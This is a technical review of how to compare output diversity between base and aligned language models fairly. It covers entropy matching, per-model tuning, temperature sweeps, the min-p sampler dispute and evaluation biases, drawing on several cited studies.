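Two models with the same average entropy can still distribute it differently over a text. Suppose one model's entropy rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 nats over a story, while another's falls steadily from 1.5 to 0.5. Both average 1 nat. But the second model's sampling is more varied at the start, where a few words can determine what the story is about. The first model's is more varied at the end, where the extra variation may only change details or make the text incoherent.

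Whether two models match in average entropy also depends on the length of the samples. If a base model's entropy rises linearly from 0.6 to 1.6 nats over 1,000 tokens, it averages 0.7 nats over the first 200 tokens and 1.1 over all 1,000. An aligned model with a constant entropy of 0.7 nats would match it over 200 tokens but average 0.4 nats less over the full text.

Published measurements disagree about whether entropy rises or falls as a base model generates text. Cao and colleagues found that it rises when they sample at T = 1 without truncation, while Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls at T = 1 and top-p 0.9. Both teams tested base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The main remaining candidates are the differences in truncation and tasks.

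Cao and colleagues explain the rise in entropy with a simplified model in which a generator behaves normally until it happens to produce a token that it saw only once in training. From then on, it draws from a much more random distribution. If the chance of this is one in a thousand per token, 64% of texts have made the switch by token 1,024, and average entropy has risen accordingly. Nucleus sampling truncates the distribution at every step, discarding the least likely tokens, so it should prevent many of these switches.

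Both teams had base models continue stories, but from different starting points. Cao and colleagues gave each model 128 tokens of a human-written text to continue, which would already remove much of the early uncertainty about subject and style. From that point on, the models' log loss on the human originals stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, so the text itself gives little reason for entropy to change much. Yang and colleagues measured from the first token of the output, and some of their prompts contained very little information. Their curves can therefore include an early fall that Cao and colleagues' set-up would miss.

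In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the output. They conclude that the decline is largely independent of the task and comes from the model conditioning on its own text. Unexpected material in the context can temporarily reverse the decline. This fits well with the derailment account, because a rare token is unexpected material that the model itself generated. Such tokens accumulate when the tail is intact, but they are less common when it is removed, so the narrowing dominates.

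So truncation is the more likely explanation for why the rise disappears, while the starting point may add to the fall. These two sets of results don't isolate either effect. A direct test would be to run the same base model on the same prompts with and without top-p 0.9 and plot entropy by position.

Alignment reduces the branching factor most in the first positions of an output. A single temperature that equalises the models' average entropy may therefore leave the aligned model with fewer choices than the base model at the start and more later on. If the aligned model's outputs were then less varied in meaning, the cause could be where those choices occur rather than the amount of entropy.

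One remedy is to match entropy separately for, say, the first 50 tokens and the rest. Another is to control randomness during generation with a sampler such as Mirostat, which Basu and colleagues published in 2021. Mirostat holds perplexity, the exponential of average surprise, near a chosen target. After each token, it compares that token's surprise with the target, then tightens or loosens its truncation for the next one. Running two models with the same target would bring both their averages and their profiles closer together.

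This would still not match entropy exactly, because Mirostat uses the surprise under the learned distribution. If truncation leaves only one token, with a learned probability of 25%, its surprise is 1.39 nats but the effective entropy is zero. Mirostat also only truncates, so it cannot make a sharp aligned model more random than it is at T = 1.

### Matching a model to its training data

The clearest published test of matching by temperature compares base models with their training data. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave each model the first few tokens of short passages from its training data and compared its continuations with the real ones. By default, the model received three tokens and generated two.

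Each opening usually has only one real continuation, so entropy can't be calculated separately for every opening. A measure based on similarity avoids this problem. A neural network turns each opening and continuation into a vector, and an entropy is computed from the similarities between all the pairs. Subtracting the entropy of the openings alone leaves the variety that the continuations add. The exponential of the result is an effective number of distinguishable continuations. This measure is different from the next-token entropy used in the matching procedure above.

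With 20,000 samples, the effective number was 339 for OLMo's training data and 297 for continuations sampled from the model's full distribution. Top-p 0.9 reduced the model's number to 287. Counting country names also shows that the model named a narrower range of countries, with an effective number of 42 compared with 54 in the training continuations.

Wu and Farnia then raised the temperature to try to close the gap. This failed in the range they first tried, but they later matched the data's conditional entropy at T ≈ 1.9. They checked the result with two further measures. Precision is the share of the output that falls within the estimated range of real continuations. External log loss is the average surprise of the continuations under an independent language model, given the same openings.

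| Continuations | Precision | External log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.000 | 4.679 |
| OLMo at T ≈ 1.9 | 0.930 | 4.938 |
| OLMo, outputs reweighted | 0.979 | 3.713 |

At matched entropy, 7% of the model's output lay outside the range of the data, and the continuations were less predictable to the independent model than real ones. The temperature gave the right amount of variety, but some of it was the wrong kind. This is to be expected, because raising the temperature moves every next-token distribution closer to uniform, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* notes.

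The last row shows Wu and Farnia's alternative, which generates several continuations and gives more weight to underrepresented ones. They treat its lower log loss as an advantage. But if the aim is to resemble the data, its 3.713 is a worse match for real text's 4.679 than the high-temperature result is. The reweighted continuations are more predictable than real text, while the high-temperature ones are less predictable. Wu and Farnia also give no entropy for the reweighted continuations in this comparison, so the table does not show that reweighting is a better way to reach the same entropy.

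The study identifies the model in the temperature test only as "OLMo". Its general set-up specifies OLMo-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, and the researchers ran a later 7B model separately. The test shows that matching entropy can leave, or even create, differences in quality, but it does not measure any effect of alignment because it included no aligned model. The exact temperature also may not carry over to other settings, since the gap grew with more samples and longer continuations and shrank when the model received a longer opening.

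The result also seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that base models are too random at T = 1 and need a lower temperature to match human text. Wu and Farnia had to raise it. Both studies include models from the Pythia family, so differences between models cannot fully explain the conflict. Cao and colleagues used token probabilities over as many as 1,024 tokens, which gives errors time to accumulate. Wu and Farnia measured variety between vectors for continuations of 2 to 64 tokens. A researcher trying to match "entropy" may therefore raise or lower the temperature depending on which entropy and what length of text they choose.

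## Choosing settings separately for each model

Entropy matching gives each model its own temperature to make the two models equally random. Per-model tuning instead gives each model the settings that suit it best, even if their entropies differ. These settings come from either the developer's recommendation or a search.

Developers' recommended settings require no tuning by the researcher, and if people follow them, the results reflect what users of each model get. However, the objective behind a recommendation may be unclear. If one developer aimed for coherent prose and another for correct answers, a researcher who follows both recommendations is comparing models under settings chosen for different purposes.

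Recommended settings may also differ in more than temperature. For the base version of Olmo 3, the recommended settings are T = 1.0 and top-p 0.7, but Karouzos and colleagues sampled it at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The effects of the higher recommended temperature and lower recommended top-p partly cancel out. In the earlier example with 33 possible answers, the base model has 2.6 effective choices at the recommended settings and 2.2 at those Karouzos and colleagues used.

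### How the objective decides the result

A search tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best on a stated objective. The choice of objective can make the diversity gap large or remove it.

Suppose the base model is the same as in the 33-answer example (40%, 20% and 10% for the good answers and 1% for each poor one), but the aligned model now gives the good answers 80%, 10% and 7% and each poor one 0.1%. Suppose also that people give the good answers 50%, 25% and 15% of the time and spread the other 10% evenly over the poor ones. The table shows the results of searching temperatures from 0 to 1 for three objectives.

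| Objective | T, base | T, aligned | Effective choices, base | Effective choices, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest poor answers | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lowest log loss on people's answers | 0.76 | 1 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Most effective choices | 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 2.2 |

Tuning for accuracy removes the gap, because both models then always give their most likely answer. Tuning for diversity makes the gap as large as the range allows, and tuning for similarity to people gives a result in between.

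The range of temperatures searched also matters. In the second row, the aligned model's best temperature is at the upper limit, which suggests that the limit was too low. If the range extends to 1.5, the aligned model's log loss is lowest at T ≈ 1.40, where it has 5.0 effective choices, slightly more than the base model's 4.8. But when the objective is diversity, the wider range increases the gap, to 20.9 effective choices for the base model and 6.2 for the aligned model.

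If post-training only multiplied the base model's scores by a constant, a wide enough search would select the same distribution for both models and remove the gap for any of these objectives. A gap that remains after a fair search is therefore evidence that post-training did more than sharpen the distribution. The absence of a gap isn't evidence that post-training only sharpened it, because at a temperature near zero almost any two models will have one choice each.

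All five models in Yang and Holtzman's results were most accurate at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.9, so tuning each one for accuracy would give them all the same settings. At those settings, the base and aligned models also had almost equal branching factors.

The studies covered so far only partly address the other two objectives. Mohammadi chose T = 1 to maximise variation but did not search for the best setting. Cao et al. and Wu and Farnia compared base models with human text at several temperatures, but neither team tuned an aligned model in the same way, so their results don't show what would happen to the gap.

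### The Olmo 3 study

Karouzos and colleagues knew that the base model's recommended temperature was 1.0, but they sampled every model at the same settings to keep the comparison controlled. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the others came from three lines of post-training:

- Think (three versions) starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning by two other models. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers follow.
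- Instruct (three versions) starts from the fine-tuned Think model and repeats the same three stages. Its fine-tuning data come from more sources and leave out the reasoning.
- RL-Zero (six versions) applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ, and most had 500 prompts. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning and scored only the final answers.

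The table shows how much each stage changed diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full lines of training end with similar losses of diversity, but the losses occur at different stages. Since Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model, its first stage restored some of the diversity that Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because answers from only two models are likely to resemble one another. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that retraining a model that has already lost diversity may have effects of its own.

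The loss of diversity varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles, the final Think model kept 20% of the base model's diversity and the final Instruct model kept 18%. On geometry problems they kept 62% and 51%. On school mathematics questions (GSM8K), DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21% of the base score, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

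The RL-Zero models ran at the same temperature and nucleus threshold as the others and kept almost all of the base model's diversity, so equal settings do not produce a large gap in diversity by themselves. But the RL-Zero models kept many of the base model's faults too. They answered 50 to 61% of the GSM8K questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

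### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute 57 to 64% of the diversity lost on mathematics to narrowing among correct answers rather than to the removal of errors. The share is 83% on the IFEval instructions, 38% on the MBPP programming problems, and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test.

The MBPP figure doesn't match the study's detailed scores. From the base model to the final Think model, diversity of meaning fell by 0.202 among all outputs and by 0.132 among correct ones, so narrowing would account for 65% of the loss. The same calculation for the final Instruct model gives 62%, leaving 38% for the removal of errors, so the two shares may have been swapped. The detailed scores suggest that less than half of the loss on MBPP came from having fewer faulty programs.

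A separate measure, of how much correct programs differ in structure, also suggests narrowing on MBPP. On a scale from 0 (identical structures) to 1 (nothing shared), the average difference between two correct programs was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for the final Instruct model and 0.59 for the final Think model.

The HumanEval figure is also uncertain, because the base model wrote few correct programs to compare. Its success rate on a single attempt is 1.6% in one of the study's tables and 18% in another. The calculation needs at least two correct outputs per prompt, so the base model's score comes mainly from problems that were easy for it, while the aligned models' scores cover more of the test.

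The variety of a model's answers affects how much it gains from repeated attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each GSM8K question raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. The final Think model gained only 0.4 percentage points, partly because it was already right 93% of the time and partly because its answers were similar to each other.

The researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini to compare each model's stories with the base model's. It preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models more than 97% of the time, even though both models had lost 63% of the base model's diversity of meaning. Tuning for this judge's preference and tuning for diversity would therefore favour very different models.

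### What the temperature check covers

To see whether the shared settings had distorted the results, Karouzos and colleagues also ran the base model at its recommended settings. These are its average scores over the tasks.

| Measure | T = 1.0, top-p 0.7 (recommended) | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 (shared) | Average change per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.368 | 0.323 | −11% |
| Wording | 0.509 | 0.425 | −18% |
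| Logic | 1.058 | 1.025 | −3% |

The shared settings lowered the base model's diversity on all three measures, but by much less than the 62% fall in diversity of meaning between the base model and the first Think stage. If anything, they made the loss look smaller. The fine-tuned Think model's average score for meaning was 0.120, which is 63% below the base model's average at the shared settings and 67% below its average at the recommended ones. (The 62% is an average of the losses on each task, so it differs slightly.)

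The effect of the shared settings varied by task. They lowered the base model's diversity of meaning by about a third on MBPP, from 0.431 to 0.291, but raised it by 10% on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. A single average correction would therefore be wrong for many tasks.

The check leaves out the aligned models, which the researchers sampled only at T = 0.6. At T = 1.0 their answers might vary more, and the gap could be smaller. To close it, the fine-tuned Think model's score for meaning would have to triple to reach the base model's 0.368. But Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that changes at sampling time alone cannot solve the problem. Testing that would require raising the aligned models' temperature and checking whether their answers were still good.

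The check also changes temperature and top-p together, and their effects partly cancel out. The modest 11% change therefore doesn't mean that temperature has little effect on the base model. Running the check at T = 1.0 and top-p 0.95 would have isolated the effect of temperature.

### Equal search effort and the min-p dispute

Trying more settings for one model than for another can favour the first model. Suppose two models have the same true score at every setting, but random error gives each measured score a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten scores will be about 1.5 points above the true score on average, while a single score will be right on average. A researcher who tries ten settings for one model and one for the other will therefore tend to find a difference that doesn't exist.

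This problem was central to a dispute about the min-p sampler. Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed it, reported that it gave better and more varied text than other samplers, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. They found that, in the comparisons judged by a language model, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain temperature sampling.

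They then ran their own search on GSM8K, using base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models. They tried 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six thresholds each for min-p, top-p and top-k. To tune each sampler equally, they picked the same number of settings at random for each one, recorded the best accuracy, and averaged the result over 150 repetitions. They did this for every number of settings from 1 to 100.

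With equal search effort, the samplers performed about the same. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. The min-p researchers objected that the search had used a prompt format meant for Llama models on every model. A second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p now did better on two instruction-tuned Gemma models.

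The critics also found unequal settings in the original human evaluation. One condition used a top-p threshold of 0.1, which often leaves only one token. The min-p researchers told them that this condition was experimental, and later ran a new study with top-p thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p came out ahead in the new study only in conditions where it scored lower than it did in other conditions.

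In the revised version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend their approach without naming the critics. They say they compared samplers at fixed temperatures because users commonly pick a temperature and keep it, and that they based their thresholds on earlier research and practical guidelines. They also plot accuracy against diversity across many settings, a comparison that depends less on any one setting.

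Their results for Mistral 7B on GSM8K show why the two sides could disagree. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Sampler | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 |

At T = 1.5, min-p is far better than top-p. But if each sampler runs at its best temperature in the table, top-p leads by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The critics accept that min-p may have an advantage at high temperatures. That advantage matters to someone with a reason to use T = 1.5, but not to someone who only wants correct answers and can choose any temperature.

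Using the same sampling settings for a base model and its aligned version can distort the comparison. At T = 1 without truncation, Llama-3-70B was 12 points less accurate than its aligned version, but the difference was half a point when each model used its best settings. A fair search for those settings should use the same number of settings, prompts and outputs for both models. If either model's best temperature is at the edge of the range tested, the search should extend the range. Choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another prevents lucky scores in the search from inflating the reported results.

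### Prompts as part of the setting

A base model and an aligned model can run at the same temperature but receive different prompts. A base model continues documents, so researchers usually give it a few examples or the beginning of a suitable document. An aligned model normally receives its prompt in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The prompt changes the probabilities before temperature rescales them, so using the same temperature doesn't remove the effect of different prompts.

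*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that structured chat templates significantly reduced the variety of meanings and topics in instruction-tuned models' output. The researchers compared chat templates only with a format they call "simple-steer" and relied on automatic scores for individual replies. They note that other kinds of prompt might give different results. Still, if a study uses a chat template only for the aligned model, some of the diversity gap it measures may come from the template.

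Running the aligned model both with and without its template can separate the effect of training from the effect of the template. Suppose the base model scores 0.50 for diversity of meaning, while the aligned model scores 0.25 with the template and 0.35 without it. The usual comparison would show a loss of 0.25, but removing the template recovers 0.10 of that. The remaining 0.15 is a better estimate of what training changed, though the aligned model's answers may also be worse without the format it was trained on, so their quality needs checking too.

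The base model's examples need similar care. If they are all short, cheerful poems, the model will probably write more of them. Using different examples for each of the 16 outputs would add variety that comes from the prompt. It is better to keep the examples fixed within each set of outputs and repeat the test with several sets of examples.

Karouzos and colleagues tested another part of the format by starting each of the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered without reasoning first. They report that this restored no diversity in any task, and conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights and not in the reasoning format.

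Their detailed scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. When the final Think model answered without reasoning, its diversity of meaning rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On the twelve non-summary tasks, it changed by less than 0.06. The extra variety may partly reflect worse summaries, because the share of Reddit summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%. Even so, a change of format can close most of a measured gap without any change in temperature or weights.

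### Temperature in commercial interfaces

When a company runs a model on its own servers, a researcher can request a temperature but can't always tell which one the sampler uses. According to the documentation for DeepSeek-V3-0324, a chat model from March 2025, DeepSeek's API converted a requested temperature of 1.0 into 0.3. DeepSeek did this because it considered 0.3 the most suitable temperature for the model, and used it in its own app, but many developers left their requests at the default of 1.0. Another copy of the documentation, *deepseek v3 0324*, gives the formula for the lower part of the range, which multiplies the requested temperature by 0.3, so a request for 0.5 would give 0.15.

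This conversion could make identical models appear to differ in diversity. Suppose a researcher runs the 33-answer base model locally at T = 1 and requests the same temperature for an identical model through an interface that applies DeepSeek's formula. The local model would have 10.0 effective choices and the other 1.4. If the researcher assumed that both ran at T = 1, post-training would seem to have removed 86% of the effective choices, even though the models are the same.

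The conversion also means that "T = 1" can refer to different settings for the same model. A company that runs the published weights without the conversion would sample at an actual temperature of 1, while DeepSeek's interface would sample at 0.3. Results from the two services would not be comparable, even if they were reported under the same model name and temperature. The documentation covers only one model from 2025, so it doesn't establish how DeepSeek or other companies handle temperature in their 2026 models.

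If a service scales the requested temperature by a constant factor, a researcher can't detect this by varying the request, because halving the temperature squares the odds between two tokens whether the actual temperature goes from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.3 to 0.15. If the weights are public, the researcher can calculate the odds locally and compare them with the service's output. Suppose the local model favours one token over another by 4 to 1 at T = 1, and the service produces them at about 100 to 1 at the same requested temperature. Dividing the logarithm of 4 by the logarithm of 100 gives an actual temperature of about 0.3. The prompt has to be identical in both cases, including any hidden system prompt.

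An interface might also fix the temperature. If the actual value is 1 and there is no truncation, a researcher can still compare the aligned model's learned probabilities with a base model's. The researcher can also lower the base model's temperature until the entropies match. But nobody outside the company could test whether a higher temperature would restore the aligned model's variety.

An interface that fixes the temperature would be more misleading if it silently ignored requests to change it than if it returned an error. The diversity of the model's outputs would stay the same at every requested temperature, and a researcher could easily mistake that for evidence that changing the temperature cannot restore the diversity that alignment removed.

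## Comparing whole temperature sweeps at equal quality

Tuning each model's temperature separately still tests each model at only one setting, and the objective used to choose that setting can determine the result. In a temperature sweep, researchers sample each model at a range of temperatures, score the outputs at each temperature for quality and diversity, and plot one score against the other. Joining a model's points in order of temperature gives its quality–diversity curve. Researchers can then compare the two models' diversity at equal quality, or their quality at equal diversity, even if the models reach that level at different temperatures.

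If post-training had only sharpened the base model uniformly, both models would trace the same curve, reaching each point at different temperatures. Comparing full sweeps therefore removes the effect of uniform sharpening without requiring an estimate of its strength. Any gap between the curves that is larger than sampling error must have another cause.

### Reading two curves

One curve dominates another if it has higher quality at every level of diversity. If the curves cross, neither model is better overall, and the choice depends on how much variety the task needs.

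The example with 33 possible answers can show both cases. Compare its base model (40%, 20% and 10% for the good answers, 1% for each poor one) with the two aligned models used so far and a third, narrow one:

- The even model gives each good answer a third of the probability and never answers poorly.
- The peaked model gives the good answers 80%, 10% and 7%, and each poor answer 0.1%.
- The narrow model gives two of the good answers 48.5% each, never gives the remaining one, and gives each poor answer 0.1%.

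The table shows how often each model answers poorly when its temperature is set to produce a given number of effective choices.

| Effective choices | Base | Even | Peaked | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.5% | out of reach | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 3.0 | 4.9% | 0% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| 5.0 | 13.5% | out of reach | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| 10.0 | 30% | out of reach | 31% | 35% |

The base model does better than the peaked model in every row of the table. The peaked model looks like a clear improvement at T = 1 because only 3% of its answers are poor, compared with 30% of the base model's, but someone who wanted fewer poor answers could have lowered the base model's temperature instead.

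The narrow model makes fewer mistakes than the base model until about 2.3 effective choices, where their curves cross. Beyond that point it makes more, because it has lost a good answer and can only add variety by giving more poor ones.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, offer a way to choose between crossing curves. They score a model by

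G = Q + λH

where Q is average quality, H is entropy and λ is the value that the task places on diversity. If Q is the share of good answers and H is in nats, the narrow model at its best temperature beats the base model at its best when λ is below about 0.12, and loses when λ is higher. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) reports a similar view in the literature, that factual questions call for little diversity and storytelling for a lot. A researcher who finds crossing curves should therefore report where they cross.

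### Curves that cover different ranges

The even model's curve is a single point. It beats the base model at three effective choices but can't reach ten, so neither model is better across the whole range.

Real models can have the same problem. An aligned model may become incoherent before it is as varied as the base model, and a base model may never match the aligned model's quality, even at a temperature near zero. It makes sense to extend both sweeps until the text breaks down at high temperature and stops varying at low temperature, then compare the curves only where they overlap. If one model reaches levels of diversity or quality that the other can't, that is a separate finding, and extrapolating the shorter curve would hide it.

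A curve can also bend back on itself. Zhang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences to which a model had assigned varying likelihoods. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, because the most likely texts tended to be repetitive. A model may therefore lose both quality and diversity at very low temperatures, and there is no reason to use those settings when a slightly higher temperature improves both.

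### Text-generating GANs

Temperature sweeps come from an earlier dispute about generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains one network to generate text and another to distinguish that text from real examples. Several research groups reported that GANs produced better text than ordinary language models, but many did not check whether the text was also less varied.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that lowering an ordinary model's temperature was enough to overturn this result. One standard test used a small network with random weights to produce the training text, so researchers could calculate exactly how likely that network was to produce each text a model generated. A lower score in the table means the network was more likely to produce the text.

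| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary model, T = 1 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary model, T = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, T = 0.001 | 4.58 |

The ordinary model comes last at T = 1 but beats every GAN at T = 0.4. A model that produces the same text over and over gets the best score, so we can learn little from the test about which model is more useful.

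Caccia and colleagues then swept the temperature and measured diversity as well as quality. The ordinary model had a better quality-diversity curve than the GANs on both the artificial text and news articles, although one related method came close to it on the artificial text. The researchers had searched more widely for a good GAN, trying 300 configurations of their own GAN on each dataset and only 50 of the ordinary model.

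They also found that a model's entropy dropped sharply as soon as GAN training began. Part of the GANs' apparent advantage was therefore an improvement that lowering the temperature could also produce. They describe models as having different "implicit" temperatures, which is also the problem with comparing base and aligned models at T = 1. The parallel is limited, because GANs and ordinary models are both trained to imitate the training text, while alignment trains a model to produce a different kind of text.

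*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reported better results for a later GAN. In a temperature sweep, the GAN scored slightly higher than an ordinary model on overall similarity to real text. A second pair of measures suggested that the ordinary model's output was more varied, so the result depended on the measure used.

### What human ratings miss

Human ratings of single texts measure quality well but diversity poorly. If a model always returns the same excellent sentence, a rater who sees one output at a time has no reason to mark it down. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) introduces a score called HUSE to detect this lack of diversity.

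HUSE is twice the error rate of a classifier that distinguishes a model's text from reference text, usually written by people. A score of 1 means that the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means that it makes no errors. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier needs only a text's probability under the model and its probability under the reference distribution. The model provides the first probability, but nobody can calculate the second, so they replaced it with the average of 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how typical the text was. On Reddit comments, these average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the comments occurred.

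Running the classifier on the human ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. The diversity score is then

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

so diversity falls when the model's probabilities expose differences that raters can't see. The researchers tested two tasks at two temperatures, with 100 model texts and 100 reference texts for each.

| Task and temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
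| Headlines, T = 1 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines, T = 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Conversation, T = 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Conversation, T = 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improves ratings but reduces the overall score, because the model no longer produces many of the things people write. A comparison of base and aligned models that relied on ratings could miss the same loss of variety. HUSE, however, requires the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide, and it penalises an aligned model for differing from the reference text even where users prefer the difference.

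Zhang and colleagues sampled continuations of 48 prompts from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using four sampling methods at five settings each, and collected over 38,000 paired human ratings. At equal entropy, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling gave text of similar quality except at low entropy, where nucleus sampling did best and temperature worst. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison has to cover a range of entropy levels, since matching at one high level would have missed this difference. Nadeem and colleagues used the same kind of sweep in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020), with one pair of automatic scores and one pair based on human judgement.

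These differences between samplers also affect comparisons between models. If a researcher traces one model's curve with temperature alone and the other's with temperature and top-p, part of the gap at the low-diversity end may come from top-p.

The fourth method Zhang and colleagues tested applied temperature to whole texts and discarded the most likely ones. It did worse than all the token-by-token methods, which is surprising given the theoretical case for whole-text temperature and the good results Slocum and colleagues got by building it into training. Caccia and colleagues had found that rejecting a model's less likely sentences, which is roughly equivalent to whole-text temperature, gave slightly better automatic scores than ordinary temperature. Whole-text temperature may therefore help only with some models and measures.

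### How the quality score can settle the result

Comparing sweeps at equal quality is only as reliable as the quality score. Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, and the base and aligned models give equally useful answers at every level of diversity, so their true curves are identical. If the judge adds a point for the polite opening and neat headings of a typical chat reply, the aligned model's whole curve moves up by a point, and that model appears better at every level of diversity. Changing the temperature can't correct this, because the bias applies at every temperature.

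This could affect real comparisons. The language model that judged the Olmo 3 stories almost always preferred the aligned models' versions, but we can't tell from that preference alone how much of their advantage came from style. In West and Potts's poetry test, asking about originality would have produced a different curve from asking about pleasantness.

Automatic scores can also be misleading. Caccia and colleagues set an ordinary model's temperature so that its BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences its output shares with real text, matched that of the training data. The sentences still made little sense as a whole. To get consistently good ones, they had to lower the temperature until the score was twice that of the training data.

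Language models can also fail as judges at the high-temperature end of a sweep. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) reports that neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reliably pick the better of two responses when one or both no longer resembled natural language, and the researchers abandoned the measure. For chat replies, they used a reward model trained on the same preference data as the models they were testing. This is reasonable for comparing two preference-trained models, but in a comparison with a base model, it would favor the aligned model for matching the preferences it was trained on.

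The safest quality scores measure something that style can't change, such as whether a program passes its tests. For stories and advice, a researcher could rewrite all the outputs in one plain style before judging them, though this might also remove real differences. A researcher could also use two scores with opposite biases, such as a chat reward model and a rating of how much a text resembles ordinary human writing. If the same model dominates on both, style is unlikely to explain the result.

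### Two recent sweeps

Judging moves in board games need not depend on taste, because a program can work out the best ones. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) used tic-tac-toe and three variants. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on positions paired with one of the best moves, then had the original and fine-tuned models play without reasoning first at T = 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3. They measured quality by Elo rating, the system used in chess, and diversity by the entropy of the move sequences in whole games. The table shows how much entropy rose at each temperature step, with 95% confidence intervals.

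| Change in temperature | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | +0.727 (0.644 to 0.814) | +0.088 (0.023 to 0.148) |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | +0.481 (0.392 to 0.566) | +0.059 (−0.003 to 0.120) |

Over the whole range, the original model gained 1.21 and the fine-tuned model 0.15, about an eighth as much. On the plot of Elo against diversity, the original model's results spread out while the fine-tuned model's stay clustered.

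Sha and colleagues use "base" to mean the model before their own fine-tuning. That model, Qwen3-8B, had already been instruction-tuned, as one of their captions notes, so the experiment compares two stages of post-training. It shows what narrow training on single moves can do, which may differ from the effect of general alignment.

The sweep also stops at too low a temperature to rule out that a higher one would restore the lost variety. If a model's odds of choosing one move over another are 999 to 1 at T = 1, they are still about 203 to 1 at T = 1.3 and fall to 10 to 1 at T = 3. But at T = 3 the model might fail to state its move in the required format, and only a longer sweep could show whether variety returns before that happens.

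*Intent Factored Generation* does include pretrained models. It mainly proposes having a model write a few keywords at a high temperature, then a full response based on them at a lower one. In one experiment, base and instruction-tuned Qwen models wrote reader comments on news articles with and without this method, and the researchers plotted the diversity of meaning against temperature. To measure diversity, they had a language model judge whether each pair of comments was similar, grouped similar comments, and calculated the entropy of the groups.

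The instruction-tuned models had significantly lower semantic entropy than the base models. The researchers read the comments and marked the temperature at which each model's comments became incoherent or irrelevant. Writing keywords first increased diversity at a given temperature in both kinds of model, and the base model's comments stayed coherent and relevant up to a higher temperature.

This is close to the comparison a sweep is meant to provide, but the plot has temperature on one axis instead of quality. The breakdown points set only a minimum standard, based on the researchers' own reading, and one model's comments could still be much better than the other's above that minimum. The grouping can also hide variety, because if comment A is similar to B, and B to C, all three go into one group even when A and C have little in common.

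### Whether the lost diversity was useful

Comparing the curves at equal quality removes part of the base model's advantage in diversity, because some of its variety consists of bad answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, go further and argue that most of the apparent drop in diversity after alignment comes from the suppression of irrelevant and unhelpful content and from longer answers that each combine information the base model would spread over several. They found little evidence that alignment suppresses useful information.

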